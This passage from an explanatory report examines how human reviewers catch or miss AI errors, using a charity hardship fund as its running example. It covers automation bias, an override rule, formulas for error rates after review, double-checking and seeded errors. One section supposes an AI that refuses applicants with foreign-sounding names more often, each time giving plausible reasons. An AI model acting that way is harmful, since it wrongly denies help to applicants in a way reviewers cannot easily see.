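Reviewers also lose accuracy when they give correct AI advice too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested this with 227 radiologists who read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The researchers scored their answers against the combined view of five experienced specialists.

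The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet showing radiologists its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Diagnoses improved when the prediction was very confident and got worse when it was uncertain. The clinical history, which the AI did not have, also improved diagnoses. The radiologists shifted their answers towards the AI's, but by too little. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, though both were based on the same image.

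A simplified version of the model in the study shows the effect of each mistake. Starting from even chances, the odds after hearing from both sides are:

combined odds = reviewer's odds × (AI's odds)^w

The weight w is 1 if the reviewer counts the AI's evidence in full and less than 1 if the reviewer discounts it. Suppose a volunteer's own reading puts the odds at 2 to 1 against an applicant qualifying, while the AI's output is worth odds of 9 to 1 in favour. If these are independent pieces of evidence, the combined odds are 9 / 2, or 4.5 to 1 in favour, a chance of 82%. A volunteer who gives the AI a weight of one half gets √9 / 2, or 1.5 to 1, a chance of only 60%. A different error is to count the same evidence twice. If the volunteer and the AI each put the odds at 3 to 1 against because of the same blurred payslip, multiplying gives 9 to 1 against, or 90% certainty that the applicant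 doesn't qualify, when the payslip justifies only 75%.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these mistakes. Their AI was an image classifier from 2019, so the result is better evidence of how people weigh advice than of what AI can now do. *Man and machine* cites a laboratory experiment with a similar result, in which Grgić-Hlača and colleagues found that people changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice.

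Past errors can make the discounting worse. De-Arteaga and colleagues review research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm fail stop using it even when it would help them. At the fund, a volunteer who caught the AI misreading fortnightly pay in March may distrust its rent calculations in April, even though these are a separate task and may be correct.

### Studies with language models

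The tools in the hotline, bail and X-ray studies gave reviewers a score, a probability or a fixed recommendation, whereas a language model also gives arguments for its answer. The closest recent studies of language models tested doctors, mostly on written cases. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a model's help, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model was right and the physician wrong, physicians accepted its answer 64.3% of the time. When the physician was right and the model wrong, they kept their own answer 64.6% of the time. Reviewers evidently still under-rely on advice when it comes from a language model, and they also over-rely on it.

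Physicians were more likely to accept an answer that had a citation, whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 77% of the useful corrections that came with a supporting citation and 34% of those without one. They resisted 35% of the wrong answers that had a citation and 92% of those that had none. The two groups of answers may have differed in other ways, so the citations may not explain the whole gap. Even so, a fund whose AI writes "refused under rule 4" beside each proposal should expect volunteers to find that reference persuasive whether or not rule 4 applies.

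*AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues (2026) that tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both orders improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone. In a much smaller study, *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), nine primary care physicians reviewed a model's advice and often filtered it. One rejected a recommendation to start levothyroxine, a thyroid medicine, because the patient had not yet had the test that would confirm the need for it. This was a good override because the physician could name what was missing and why it mattered.

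None of these studies follows real overrides of a language model in a charity or small firm, so they can help the fund write a rule but can't prove that it works.

### An override rule

The successful overrides in these studies mostly drew on relevant information that the algorithm lacked or had wrong. A reviewer at the fund who wants to depart from the AI's proposal should therefore do three things:

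1. Name the fact that the AI lacked or got wrong, and say how you know it.
2. Say which of the fund's criteria the fact affects, and how it changes the result.
3. Record both before the decision takes effect.

Most weak reasons for an override will fail at the second step. A judge who distrusted an out-of-state address could easily have named that fact, but would have struggled to show that it made the defendant much more likely to miss court. The record also lets the fund check later whether its overrides were right. That matters because most of the AI's proposals will be correct, and wrongly changing even a small share of those can cancel out the benefit of the errors that reviewers catch.

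A reviewer who strongly disagrees with the AI but cannot name a fact to support the disagreement should look for one, usually by phoning the applicant. If the doubt remains, the reviewer should pass the case to a second person. This lets a reviewer's experience inform the decision without letting every hunch determine it. The same process suits cases where the facts are clear but the criteria seem to give an unjust result.

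One objection to the rule is that it makes disagreeing with the AI harder than agreeing. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail decisions in which judges received recommendations in some cases and not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Her explanation is that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge, perhaps because a judge who followed one is blamed less if things go wrong. If overriding takes three written lines and agreeing takes one click, tired volunteers will agree. The fund can reduce the imbalance by keeping the override note to a sentence or two and also asking for a short note on confirmed refusals, such as the income figure and pay period that the volunteer checked on the form. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy likewise advises organisations to make overrides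 easy and to document each one.

### The rule applied to two applications

A man asks for £240 towards rent arrears. The AI proposes a refusal because his payslips show £520 a week and the fund's limit is £400. The volunteer knows that the warehouse named on the payslips closed last Friday. This local knowledge doesn't show whether he lost his job, because he might have moved to another site, so she phones him. He confirms that he has lost his job and sends a photograph of the redundancy letter. The fund's criteria count current income, and his is now about £90 a week. She could add the letter to the file and run the AI again, which may remove the need for an override. If it still proposes a refusal, she approves the grant and writes: "Job ended Friday, letter seen. Current income £90 a week, limit £400."

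A couple ask for £150 towards a washing machine, and the AI proposes approval. The volunteer wants to refuse. He has seen the husband in the pub several times this month, and last week the fund discovered that another applicant had forged a payslip. The forgery may be influencing him even though it doesn't involve this couple, just as an unrelated violent crime influenced the weaker judges. The AI lacked the information about the pub visits, but the criteria cover only income, savings and need. The override therefore fails at the second step, and the approval stands.

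Suppose instead he had heard that the couple's landlord replaced their washing machine on Monday. This affects whether they need the grant, so he should look into it. But he only heard it second-hand, and the couple would lose the grant if he acted on it, so he should phone them and let them answer before he changes anything. If they say the landlord replaced the cooker and the washing machine is still broken, he has no reason to override the AI.

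## How many errors a review step removes

Reviewers correct some of the AI's wrong recommendations, but they also change some of its right ones to wrong ones. Whether the hardship fund ends up with fewer errors depends on how often each happens. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, and the wrong-override rate is the share of right recommendations that they change to wrong ones.

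### Counting errors before and after review

Suppose the AI gets 10% of the fund's 200 monthly applications wrong, which makes 20 wrong proposals and 180 right ones. Suppose also that reviewers catch 82% of the wrong proposals and wrongly override 5% of the right ones. In an average month, the proposals fall into four groups:

| | AI's proposal is wrong (20) | AI's proposal is right (180) |
|---|---|---|
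| Reviewer changes it | 16.4 errors corrected | 9 new errors |
| Reviewer leaves it | 3.6 errors remain | 171 stay right |

The fund ends the month with 3.6 + 9 = 12.6 errors instead of 20. In general, if e is the AI's error rate, c the catch rate and f the wrong-override rate:

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

Review improves accuracy only if reviewers remove more errors than they add:

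ec > (1 − e)f

If the same reviewers caught only 31% of the wrong proposals, 13.8 errors would remain, and the 9 new ones would bring the total to 22.8. The fund would make fewer errors without the review. With these values of e and f, reviewers need a catch rate above 45% to improve accuracy.

The 10% and 5% are assumptions, but both catch rates come from an experiment in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), in which people corrected 82% of mistyped figures and 31% of errors that required understanding the task's rules. Review by the fund's volunteers could therefore make payslip figures more accurate but decisions about what counts as income less accurate.

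A reviewer can notice an error and still fail to correct it. For example, if the AI proposes a grant of £180 when the right amount is £210, a volunteer might notice that £180 is wrong but change it to £150. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews of US food benefits, treats noticing and correcting as separate steps. When reviewers corrected 60% rather than all of the real errors that the AI flagged, the number of jurisdictions that met the study's target fell from 27 to 24, even with ordinary reviews of the unflagged cases.

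The formula also helps to judge the rule that reviewers must name a fact before they override the AI. The rule will probably lower both rates, because reviewers will drop some good overrides along with the bad ones. If it cut the catch rate from 60% to 50% and the wrong-override rate from 5% to 1%, the fund's errors would fall from 17 a month to about 12. The wrong overrides it prevented would outnumber the extra AI errors that reviewers missed.

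### Why review helps less as the AI improves

When the AI is wrong 10% of the time, it makes nine right proposals for every wrong one, so review reduces errors only if the catch rate is more than nine times the wrong-override rate. When the AI is wrong 2% of the time, the catch rate has to be more than 49 times the wrong-override rate.

At a 2% error rate, the fund's AI makes four mistakes a month. Reviewers who catch 60% of them correct 2.4, so review reduces total errors only if they wrongly override fewer than 2.4 of the 196 right proposals, or about 1.2%. If they kept overriding 5% of right proposals, they would add 9.8 errors and leave the fund with 11.4 instead of four. Volunteers who improved decisions last year can therefore make them worse after a software update, even if they are just as careful. They would need stronger evidence for each override than they did with the older AI.

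Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, approaches the same problem by asking how long a sensible worker would spend checking. In his model, checking stops being worthwhile once the AI's error rate falls below:

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing one)

If finding an error takes five minutes, repairing it takes ten and dealing with a missed one takes 600, the threshold is 5 / 590, or about 0.85%. When the AI's error rate is above that threshold, a worker who knows the true rate always lets through errors at 0.85%. As the AI improves, the worker spends less time checking, so the work gets faster but no more accurate.

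This is a theoretical result, and Lijo tested parts of the model only on AI reviewers. The model also leaves out wrong overrides. If a fund's reviewers sometimes overrule correct proposals, the AI error rate below which checking stops being worthwhile would be higher than 0.85%.

### Weighting errors by harm

The calculation so far treats wrongly refusing a family a cooker and awarding a grant outside the rules as equally serious errors. If the fund thinks a wrong refusal is worse, a review that reduces the number of errors can still increase the harm by adding wrong refusals.

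Suppose the AI's 20 mistakes are ten wrong refusals and ten wrong approvals, and the fund considers a wrong refusal five times as harmful. A lenient reviewer corrects five wrong refusals and one wrong approval, but approves eight people the AI rightly refused and refuses one it rightly approved. A strict reviewer corrects all ten wrong approvals and six wrong refusals, but refuses nine people who qualify.

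| | Wrong refusals | Wrong approvals | Total errors | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 |
| Lenient reviewer | 6 | 17 | 23 | 47 |
| Strict reviewer | 13 | 0 | 13 | 65 |

Compared with no review, the strict reviewer increases both the fund's accuracy and the harm done, while the lenient reviewer reduces both.

Trustees may find it hard to agree that a wrong refusal is exactly five times as bad as a wrong approval. Instead of setting a ratio, Lijo works out the ratio at which the decision would change, so trustees only have to decide whether their own would be above or below it. Here, the lenient reviewer does less harm than no review if a wrong refusal is more than 1.75 times as bad as a wrong approval, and the strict reviewer does more harm than no review if it is more than about 3.3 times as bad.

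Their answer should depend on the budget. The lenient reviewer's 17 wrong approvals would be hard to defend in a fund that runs out of money every month, because qualifying families would then go without help.

### Why a second reviewer adds less than expected

If two volunteers each catch 60% of the AI's mistakes, a fund might expect them to catch 84% together, because each mistake would have a 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% chance of getting past both. This calculation assumes that the reviewers are independent, so that a mistake one of them misses is no harder than average for the other to catch.

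Now suppose that no volunteer can spot a third of the AI's mistakes, perhaps because they all misunderstand the same rule, and that each volunteer catches 90% of the rest. One volunteer still catches 60% of all mistakes, since 90% of two thirds is 60%. Two volunteers together catch 99% of two thirds, or 66%. The second volunteer therefore catches about one more of the fund's 20 mistakes, compared with about five if they missed mistakes independently. Adding more volunteers could not raise the catch rate above two thirds.

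The best test of this comes from hospitals. *Is independent double checking superior to single checking* reports a randomised trial in which 82 nurses prepared medicines in simulations that contained deliberate errors. Nurses checking alone caught 66.3% of the errors, and pairs who each made a separate check caught 77.7%. Pairs would have caught about 89% if their checks had been fully independent. Only nurses with at least five years' experience gained from working in pairs. The others did no better, partly because they seemed to check less carefully when they knew a colleague would check too. A fund that pairs two new volunteers may gain little for the same reason.

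Pairs sometimes find as many errors as they would if each person's misses were independent. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, asked people to search noisy images for a rare letter. People working alone found 40% of the targets, so two independent searchers would find about 64%. Pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71%. However, every target was visible to somebody, and people missed targets because they were rare and time was short. Two volunteers will probably do similarly well at spotting a skipped line on a payslip, but not at spotting a mistake caused by a rule they both misunderstand.

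Everyday double checks are also much less independent than those in experiments. Westbrook, Li and Raban (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 3,563 doses for which a children's hospital required a double check. Only 1% were checked independently. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse gave the other information that could influence the check, and double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. In the cooker case, the staff member who confirmed the refusal on Thursday could see that a volunteer had already let it stand, so the two signatures probably did not represent independent checks.

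Two reviewers can also make more wrong overrides. If either volunteer can change a proposal and each independently makes wrong changes to 5% of the correct ones, together they wrongly change 9.75%, or about 18 a month. Even if they caught 84% of the errors, the fund would end up with 21 errors, one more than with no review. Cymek's pairs also raised more false alarms than people working alone, an average of 3.0 compared with 1.6.

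If two independent volunteers had to agree before changing a proposal, they would catch only 36% of the AI's mistakes but would hardly ever make a correct proposal wrong. About 13 errors would remain, compared with 17 if one volunteer reviewed alone. A fund that worries most about wrong refusals could let either volunteer overturn a refusal but require both to overturn an approval.

Using another AI as the second reviewer raises the same problem of shared mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors, and all of them together caught 93. In the seven cases that every system missed, Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. He did not count false alarms, so the pooled systems may also have raised many bad objections. *On the limits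 and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports less benefit from adding systems, because when three AIs reviewed the same paper, their criticisms tended to overlap. A second AI might help the fund find miscopied figures, but a checklist of required documents is probably better for finding a missing payslip.

### How a small team can measure its own rates

The fund can't tell from its ordinary files what share of errors its review step catches, but it can estimate that share by re-reading overrides and a random sample of confirmed proposals, and by adding known mistakes.

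#### Re-reading real cases

Overrides are the easiest place to start because there are few of them. With a catch rate of 60% and a wrong-override rate of 5%, reviewers make 21 overrides a month, 12 correct and nine wrong. Someone other than the original reviewer can recheck the form for all 21. Dividing the nine wrong overrides by the roughly 180 correct proposals gives the wrong-override rate.

To find missed errors, the same person can pick 60 confirmed proposals at random and decide each one from the original form, without seeing the earlier verdict. If 8 of the month's 179 confirmed proposals are wrong, a sample of 60 will contain about three of them on average. The fund can multiply the number found by 179/60 to estimate how many errors reviewers missed that month. Adding the good overrides to this estimate gives the AI's total errors, and the catch rate is the good overrides divided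 by that total.

Finding no errors in 60 cases is encouraging, but some may remain. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, gives a rule for samples of more than 30 cases. If no events appear in n cases, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about 3/n. For 60 cases that is 5%, so the fund could still be missing up to about nine errors a month. How thoroughly researchers looked for the events also matters, according to the guide. A sample with no errors found proves very little if the person re-reading the forms misunderstands the same rule as the volunteers.

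The fund would need far more cases to show that it could safely stop checking. Lijo calculates that 352 error-free cases are needed to show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below his example threshold of 0.85%. At 60 cases a month, the fund would need almost six months to reach that number.

#### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a known mistake that somebody places among real cases and removes before it can take effect. For example, a staff member could take an old application, change the identifying details and attach a wrong proposal. They would keep a private list of these cases and make sure that no letters or payments go out for them.

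Suppose volunteers catch 14 of 20 seeded errors. The best estimate of the catch rate is 70%, but the 95% interval is about 48% to 86%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time and the wrong-override rate is 5%, a 48% catch rate leaves about 19 errors a month and an 86% catch rate leaves about 12. The fund would have some evidence that its review helps, but would not know whether it removes one error a month or eight. Catching 56 of 80 would narrow the interval to about 59% to 79%.

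The result also depends on which errors the fund plants. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, an exercise for hospital staff with planted errors, participants handled a median of six out of eight items correctly, but only 55% noticed a documented allergy. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers and found that almost all of them caught obvious errors more often than subtle ones. A fund that plants only obvious errors will overestimate its catch rate.

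It is better to copy mistakes the AI has actually made, because these may be unusually hard for people too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that breast lesions that radiologists find hard to diagnose are also hard for AI. But if the fund copies only the mistakes it has already found, it leaves out those everyone missed, so it still needs to re-read a random sample.

Seeding can also raise the catch rate it is meant to measure. Cymek cites research showing that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and airports add fake threats to baggage scans partly to keep screeners' attention. Planting 20 extra errors in a month that already has 20 would double the number to find. Planting five a month for four months would disturb the work less, though the fund should start a new count if the AI or the rules change in that time. With six volunteers, each would also see only three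 or four of the 20 seeded errors, far too few to show whether a reviewer who missed some was careless or unlucky.

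## Where human reviewers miss AI errors

A catch rate is an average, so volunteers who catch 70% of seeded errors might be correcting nearly every miscopied payslip and almost no misapplied rules. Whether a reviewer catches an error depends on the kind of error, how the AI presents it and who is checking. Most of the evidence comes from students, pilots, teachers and paid online workers. None of the experiments in this section took place in a charity or small firm, so applying their results to the hardship fund is an inference.

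### Errors of omission and commission

Much of the early research on automation bias came from aviation. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, separates two kinds of mistake. People make an error of omission when they miss a problem because an automated aid did not flag it. They make an error of commission when they follow an automated instruction without checking it, or despite information that contradicts it. The volunteer in the cooker case made an error of commission by accepting a false reason for a refusal. If the AI had proposed a grant without mentioning that the payslip was two years old, a volunteer who also missed the date would have made an error of omission.

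Skitka tested 80 students on a simplified flight simulator. They used a joystick to follow a moving target and pressed buttons when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Of the 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

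On the six silent events, students with the aid missed an average of 2.44, while students without it missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and 23% of them followed all six. They did this even though they thought the aid was right only about 82% of the time, when it was right 94% of the time. Telling volunteers that the AI makes mistakes is therefore unlikely to be enough, because these students already overestimated how often their aid was wrong.

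The aid still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. But on the 12 events where the aid was silent or wrong, students who had it got fewer than six right on average, while the others got almost all 12 right. If the students had kept behaving the same way, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about 20% of events.

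Trained professionals make these errors too. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of aircraft with computerised displays on simulated flights where they could make both kinds of error. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes simulator trials in which pilots were told beforehand that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system reported a fire that did not exist, virtually all of them shut down an engine.

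Shutting down a healthy engine may be a sensible precaution if ignoring a real fire would be much worse, so this doesn't prove that the pilots were careless. Aviation Today also suggests self-doubt may be involved. A pilot who has not been following events closely may assume he has missed something, rather than that the computer is wrong. A volunteer in her second week at the fund could easily react the same way to a refusal she does not understand.

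Errors of commission that look identical in the fund's records can have different causes. One volunteer never opens the payslip. Another sees the word "fortnightly" but decides that the AI must have allowed for it. A third looks at the word but doesn't take it in. Skitka designed later studies to distinguish failing to look from looking but discounting what was seen, because a reminder to open the payslip would help only the first volunteer.

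### Harsh and lenient proposals

Reviewers also have to be willing to correct the errors they can see. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, came close to testing this willingness on its own. They showed each of 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. A list showed which of the student's five answers were right, so the teachers could work out the fair score by counting. The proposed score was harsh if the student had four right answers, which made the fair score 8, and lenient if the student had only one, which made it 2. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed score to either a colleague or an AI, then asked the teachers for their own.

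All the proposals were three points away from the fair score. When a harsh proposal was attributed to a colleague, the teachers' own scores were still an average of 1.38 points from the fair score, compared with 1.58 when the same proposal was attributed to an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), which they describe as a 22% increase. The unadjusted averages differ by 0.20 points, or about 14%.

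The teachers left nearly half of the three-point error in place when they thought a colleague had made it, and slightly more than half when they thought an AI had. The difference of 0.3 points on a ten-point scale is small, and much smaller than the error they left in either case. Some may have had reasons, such as wanting to give marks for effort. But most of the remaining error seems to come from an ordinary reluctance to move far from a number someone has already proposed. A fund that hid which proposals came from the AI would still have this problem.

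When the proposed mark was lenient, the remaining gap was 1.93 points under the colleague label and 1.81 under the AI label, which is not a significant difference. The label may still affect how teachers correct lenient marks, because the adjusted confidence interval for the difference (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, a combined analysis did find that the label's effect depended on whether the mark was harsh. Teachers corrected less of the error in lenient marks than in harsh ones under both labels.

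The researchers argue that teachers accepted harsh marks from an AI because they saw it as competent and responsible. This is doubtful for two reasons. The researchers asked for these opinions after the teachers had chosen their scores, so the scores may have influenced the opinions. They also report that teachers rated the human marker's ability higher than the AI's, even when the marks were harsh.

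A wrong refusal is the fund's closest equivalent to a harsh mark. If volunteers behave like these teachers, they will let slightly more wrong refusals stand because an AI proposed them, and wrong refusals are probably the most harmful errors. But a volunteer can't adjust a refusal by one point, as a teacher can adjust a score, and the teachers' survey answers affected no real students. The effect at the fund may therefore be in the same direction but is probably different in size.

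### Copying errors and rule errors

The 82% and 31% catch rates in the earlier calculation came from an experiment by Beck and colleagues with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions. On each screen, they saw a table and a figure for one year and one category of emissions, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the "AI" figures themselves to control the errors.

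Workers caught 82% of the errors with wrong digits, such as two digits swapped, and about 77% of those in which the figure was in the table but belonged to a different year or category. They caught 31% of the errors that broke the task's rules, such as the rule that a figure must cover the whole company, even though the rules were at the bottom of every screen.

These rates are less precise than one might expect from the number of workers. The researchers scored each person on seven tables, four of which contained errors, so the result for each type of error rests on very few tables, and one confusing table could change it considerably. The study also had no group that read the tables without AI suggestions. The 31% may therefore reflect how hard the rules were, rather than the AI's suggestion misleading people who would otherwise have applied them correctly.

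Poor understanding of the rules also led workers to override correct AI answers. In one table, the AI's figure was correct, but workers had to know about two ways of counting emissions from electricity to recognise this, and only 21% accepted it. Similarly, a volunteer who doesn't know how the fund treats a lodger's wages could both accept wrong refusals and overturn correct ones.

#### When correcting the AI takes more effort

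Beck and colleagues randomly assigned half the workers to type in the correct value whenever they rejected the AI's figure. The others only had to mark it as incorrect. Those who had to type a value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. They were slightly more accurate (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis. The published version (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) emphasises the missed errors, which matter even though the extra step did not reduce overall accuracy.

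Four of the seven scored figures were wrong, whereas most of the fund's proposals are right, so a fall in wrong overrides would matter much more at the fund. This gives some support for asking reviewers to write a short note when they override the AI. That support is weaker if the missed errors are mostly wrong refusals, which the fund may consider several times as harmful.

Half the workers also heard that the most accurate 10% would receive a £0.75 bonus. The offer made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the bonus was small and most people could not expect to win it. Beck and colleagues think the workers may already have been trying their best. If so, a volunteer who doesn't understand a rule needs somebody to explain it, and more motivation won't help.

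### Wrong answers that raise confidence

A reviewer who sees a wrong AI answer can be less accurate than someone who never saw it. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, measured this in three experiments with 1,372 participants, using reasoning puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. In a classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. When asked the price of the ball, most people think of 10p, but the answer is 5p.

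In the main part of the first experiment, some people solved puzzles alone and others could consult a chatbot. The researchers had secretly instructed the chatbot to give the right answer to some puzzles and the obvious but wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. Access to a correct answer raised accuracy by 25 points, and a wrong one lowered it by about 14 (15 in the paper's summary).

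People consulted the chatbot on slightly more than half the puzzles, and when it was wrong they followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have chosen the obvious wrong answer without it. The fall in accuracy is better evidence of the harm it caused.

Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65% to 77%, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence did not fall significantly among people who received more wrong answers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara found a similar rise in confidence when online workers received a language model's suggestions for judgements on which reasonable people can disagree. The suggestions did not make the workers faster.

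The fund should not take volunteers' reports that they feel sure about their decisions since the AI arrived as evidence that the decisions have improved. But differences in a reviewer's confidence between cases can still be useful. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people were more often right on the puzzles where they felt more confident, so the fund could reasonably ask reviewers to pass on cases they are unsure about.

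#### Money and feedback together

The third experiment, with 450 people, tested whether incentives and feedback would lead people to follow fewer of the chatbot's wrong answers. One group received $0.20 and an entry into a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had solved it. Everyone also attempted one puzzle without the chatbot.

| | No incentives or feedback | Incentives and feedback |
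|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Accuracy when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Share of wrong answers overridden after consulting the chatbot | 20.0% | 42.3% |

People with incentives and feedback overrode wrong answers more than twice as often as people without them, and followed correct answers slightly more often, so they were better at telling the two apart. They still followed most of the wrong answers. They did about 19 points worse with a wrong chatbot than without one, compared with 12 points in the other group. That comparison is rough because each person had only one puzzle without the chatbot, but it suggests that incentives and feedback raised accuracy in general more than they protected people from bad advice.

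The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback. Beck and colleagues found that a bonus alone did nothing, which suggests that the feedback mattered more, though their tasks and payments were very different. The fund can't give immediate feedback on most applications because nobody yet knows the right answer.

Shaw and Nave's tasks were also very different from casework. Each puzzle had one correct answer, and people could solve it without outside information. The chatbot was wrong much more often than a useful tool would be, and its wrong answers were always the ones people find most tempting. A volunteer with a payslip and a telephone has better ways to catch an AI's mistake, but she also has more to read, and the mistake may be harder to see than a wrong answer to a puzzle.

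### Reviewers who like the AI

Beck and colleagues surveyed some of their workers about AI a week before the task. Those with favourable views missed more errors. The sceptics were more accurate, although they also rejected more correct figures. Shaw and Nave found that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In Goulas and colleagues' study, the AI label clearly widened the gap after harsh marks only among teachers who considered themselves good with technology. This is the weakest of the three results because the estimates for some groups of teachers overlap.

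None of these studies tested the effect of changing people's attitudes to AI, and people who trust AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. Beck and colleagues had survey answers from only 1,230 of their 2,784 workers. Suspicious workers also had an advantage in their test, because most of the scored figures were wrong. If the fund's AI is right nine times out of ten, a committed sceptic could do more harm by wrongly overriding it than she prevents by catching its errors.

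Still, similar results from different tasks suggest that the fund shouldn't rely only on the tool's keenest supporter to check it. In a small organisation, that person often chose the AI, set it up and trained everybody else. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* quotes Leigh Coney, a consultant, who argues that people who have promoted AI at work may unconsciously resist evidence that it is unreliable.

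### Discriminatory recommendations

Reviewers can check a miscopied income against a payslip, but they may have nothing to check a discriminatory recommendation against. Suppose 60 of the fund's 200 applicants have foreign-sounding names, and the AI proposes refusing 21 of them (35%) and 29 of the other 140 (21%). If six volunteers share the applications equally, each sees about ten applicants with foreign-sounding names, of whom the AI proposes refusing three or four. Those are too few cases for any volunteer to tell that the AI is treating the groups differently.

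Each refusal may also come with an acceptable reason. If the AI rejects blurred documents from one group but accepts them from another, the reason given for each refusal will be accurate, and a volunteer who checks the document will agree that it is blurred. To find the problem, someone would have to compare the refusals with approved applications whose documents were equally blurred.

Researchers at the University of Washington ran two studies of how people respond to biased hiring recommendations. Norton (2026), in *Recruiters Follow AI’s Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*, presents the studies as a challenge to the idea that human review protects applicants from a biased tool. This matters for small firms, which may point to their human decision-maker when asked about bias in their recruitment software.

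The 90% in the headline doesn't show that people shared the AI's bias, because someone who accepted nearly every recommendation out of habit would reach a similar figure without noticing which group the AI favoured. The result for the rejected applicant is the same either way. The figure comes from one university's research on hiring, so the fund shouldn't expect exactly 90%, but it has little reason to assume that its volunteers would notice bias case by case.

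Reviewers may also add bias. The weaker bail judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race when they overrode an algorithm. Overrides could therefore reduce or increase a difference between groups, and the fund would need figures for each group before and after review to know which had happened.

### Time pressure

Shaw and Nave's second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds for each puzzle and others unlimited time. Without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0% to 71.3% when the chatbot was right, and from 20.4% to 12.1% when it was wrong. A good AI can therefore make up for much of the accuracy lost to hurry, but a hurried reviewer with a wrong AI answer is very unlikely to get the case right.

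It is less clear that time pressure makes people more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers. In this experiment, people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers at about the same rate with the time limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). When Shaw and Nave pooled all three experiments, they found that time pressure increased uncritical acceptance, but the estimate was very imprecise.

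Time pressure also made successful overrides rare. In the pooled results, participants with the time limit rejected a wrong answer and solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases. In another 13.8%, they rejected the wrong answer but still failed, partly because running out of time counted as a failure. At the fund, a volunteer with two minutes left might sense that a refusal is wrong but not have time to work out the right decision.

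After adjusting for other differences, Beck and colleagues found that workers who spent longer on the task missed fewer errors but wrongly rejected more correct figures. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on correct ones, so the errors did not generally make them slow down.

### Rare errors and fading attention

The fund's six volunteers each check about 33 applications a month. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases, it makes about four errors a month, and each volunteer comes across one roughly every six weeks. Patrick Hall of George Washington University told American Banker that people who check something every day and find nothing wrong will "tune out". He expects the risk to be greatest with systems that are right most of the time.

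Fading attention would make it even harder for review to reduce total errors. If boredom cut the catch rate from 60% to 30%, review would reduce total errors only if the wrong-override rate stayed below about 0.6%, instead of 1.2%. A rate of 0.6% is roughly one wrong override a month among all six of the fund's volunteers.

The evidence that reviewers miss language models' errors is still thin. American Banker relies on expert opinion and a survey of 230 US bank professionals, 34% of whom chose automation bias as the human factor that most threatened their AI safety arrangements. The survey measures bankers' concerns, not how many errors their reviewers miss. In Cymek's searches of noisy images, people missed many rare targets. This is better evidence of the general problem, but looking for a letter is simpler than reading a hardship application.

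Beck and colleagues tested whether first impressions of an AI affect later review by making its first three figures either all right or all wrong. This had no clear effect on how people handled the next seven. First impressions may therefore matter less than one might expect, but three figures shown in succession can't reproduce the effect of six months of correct proposals.

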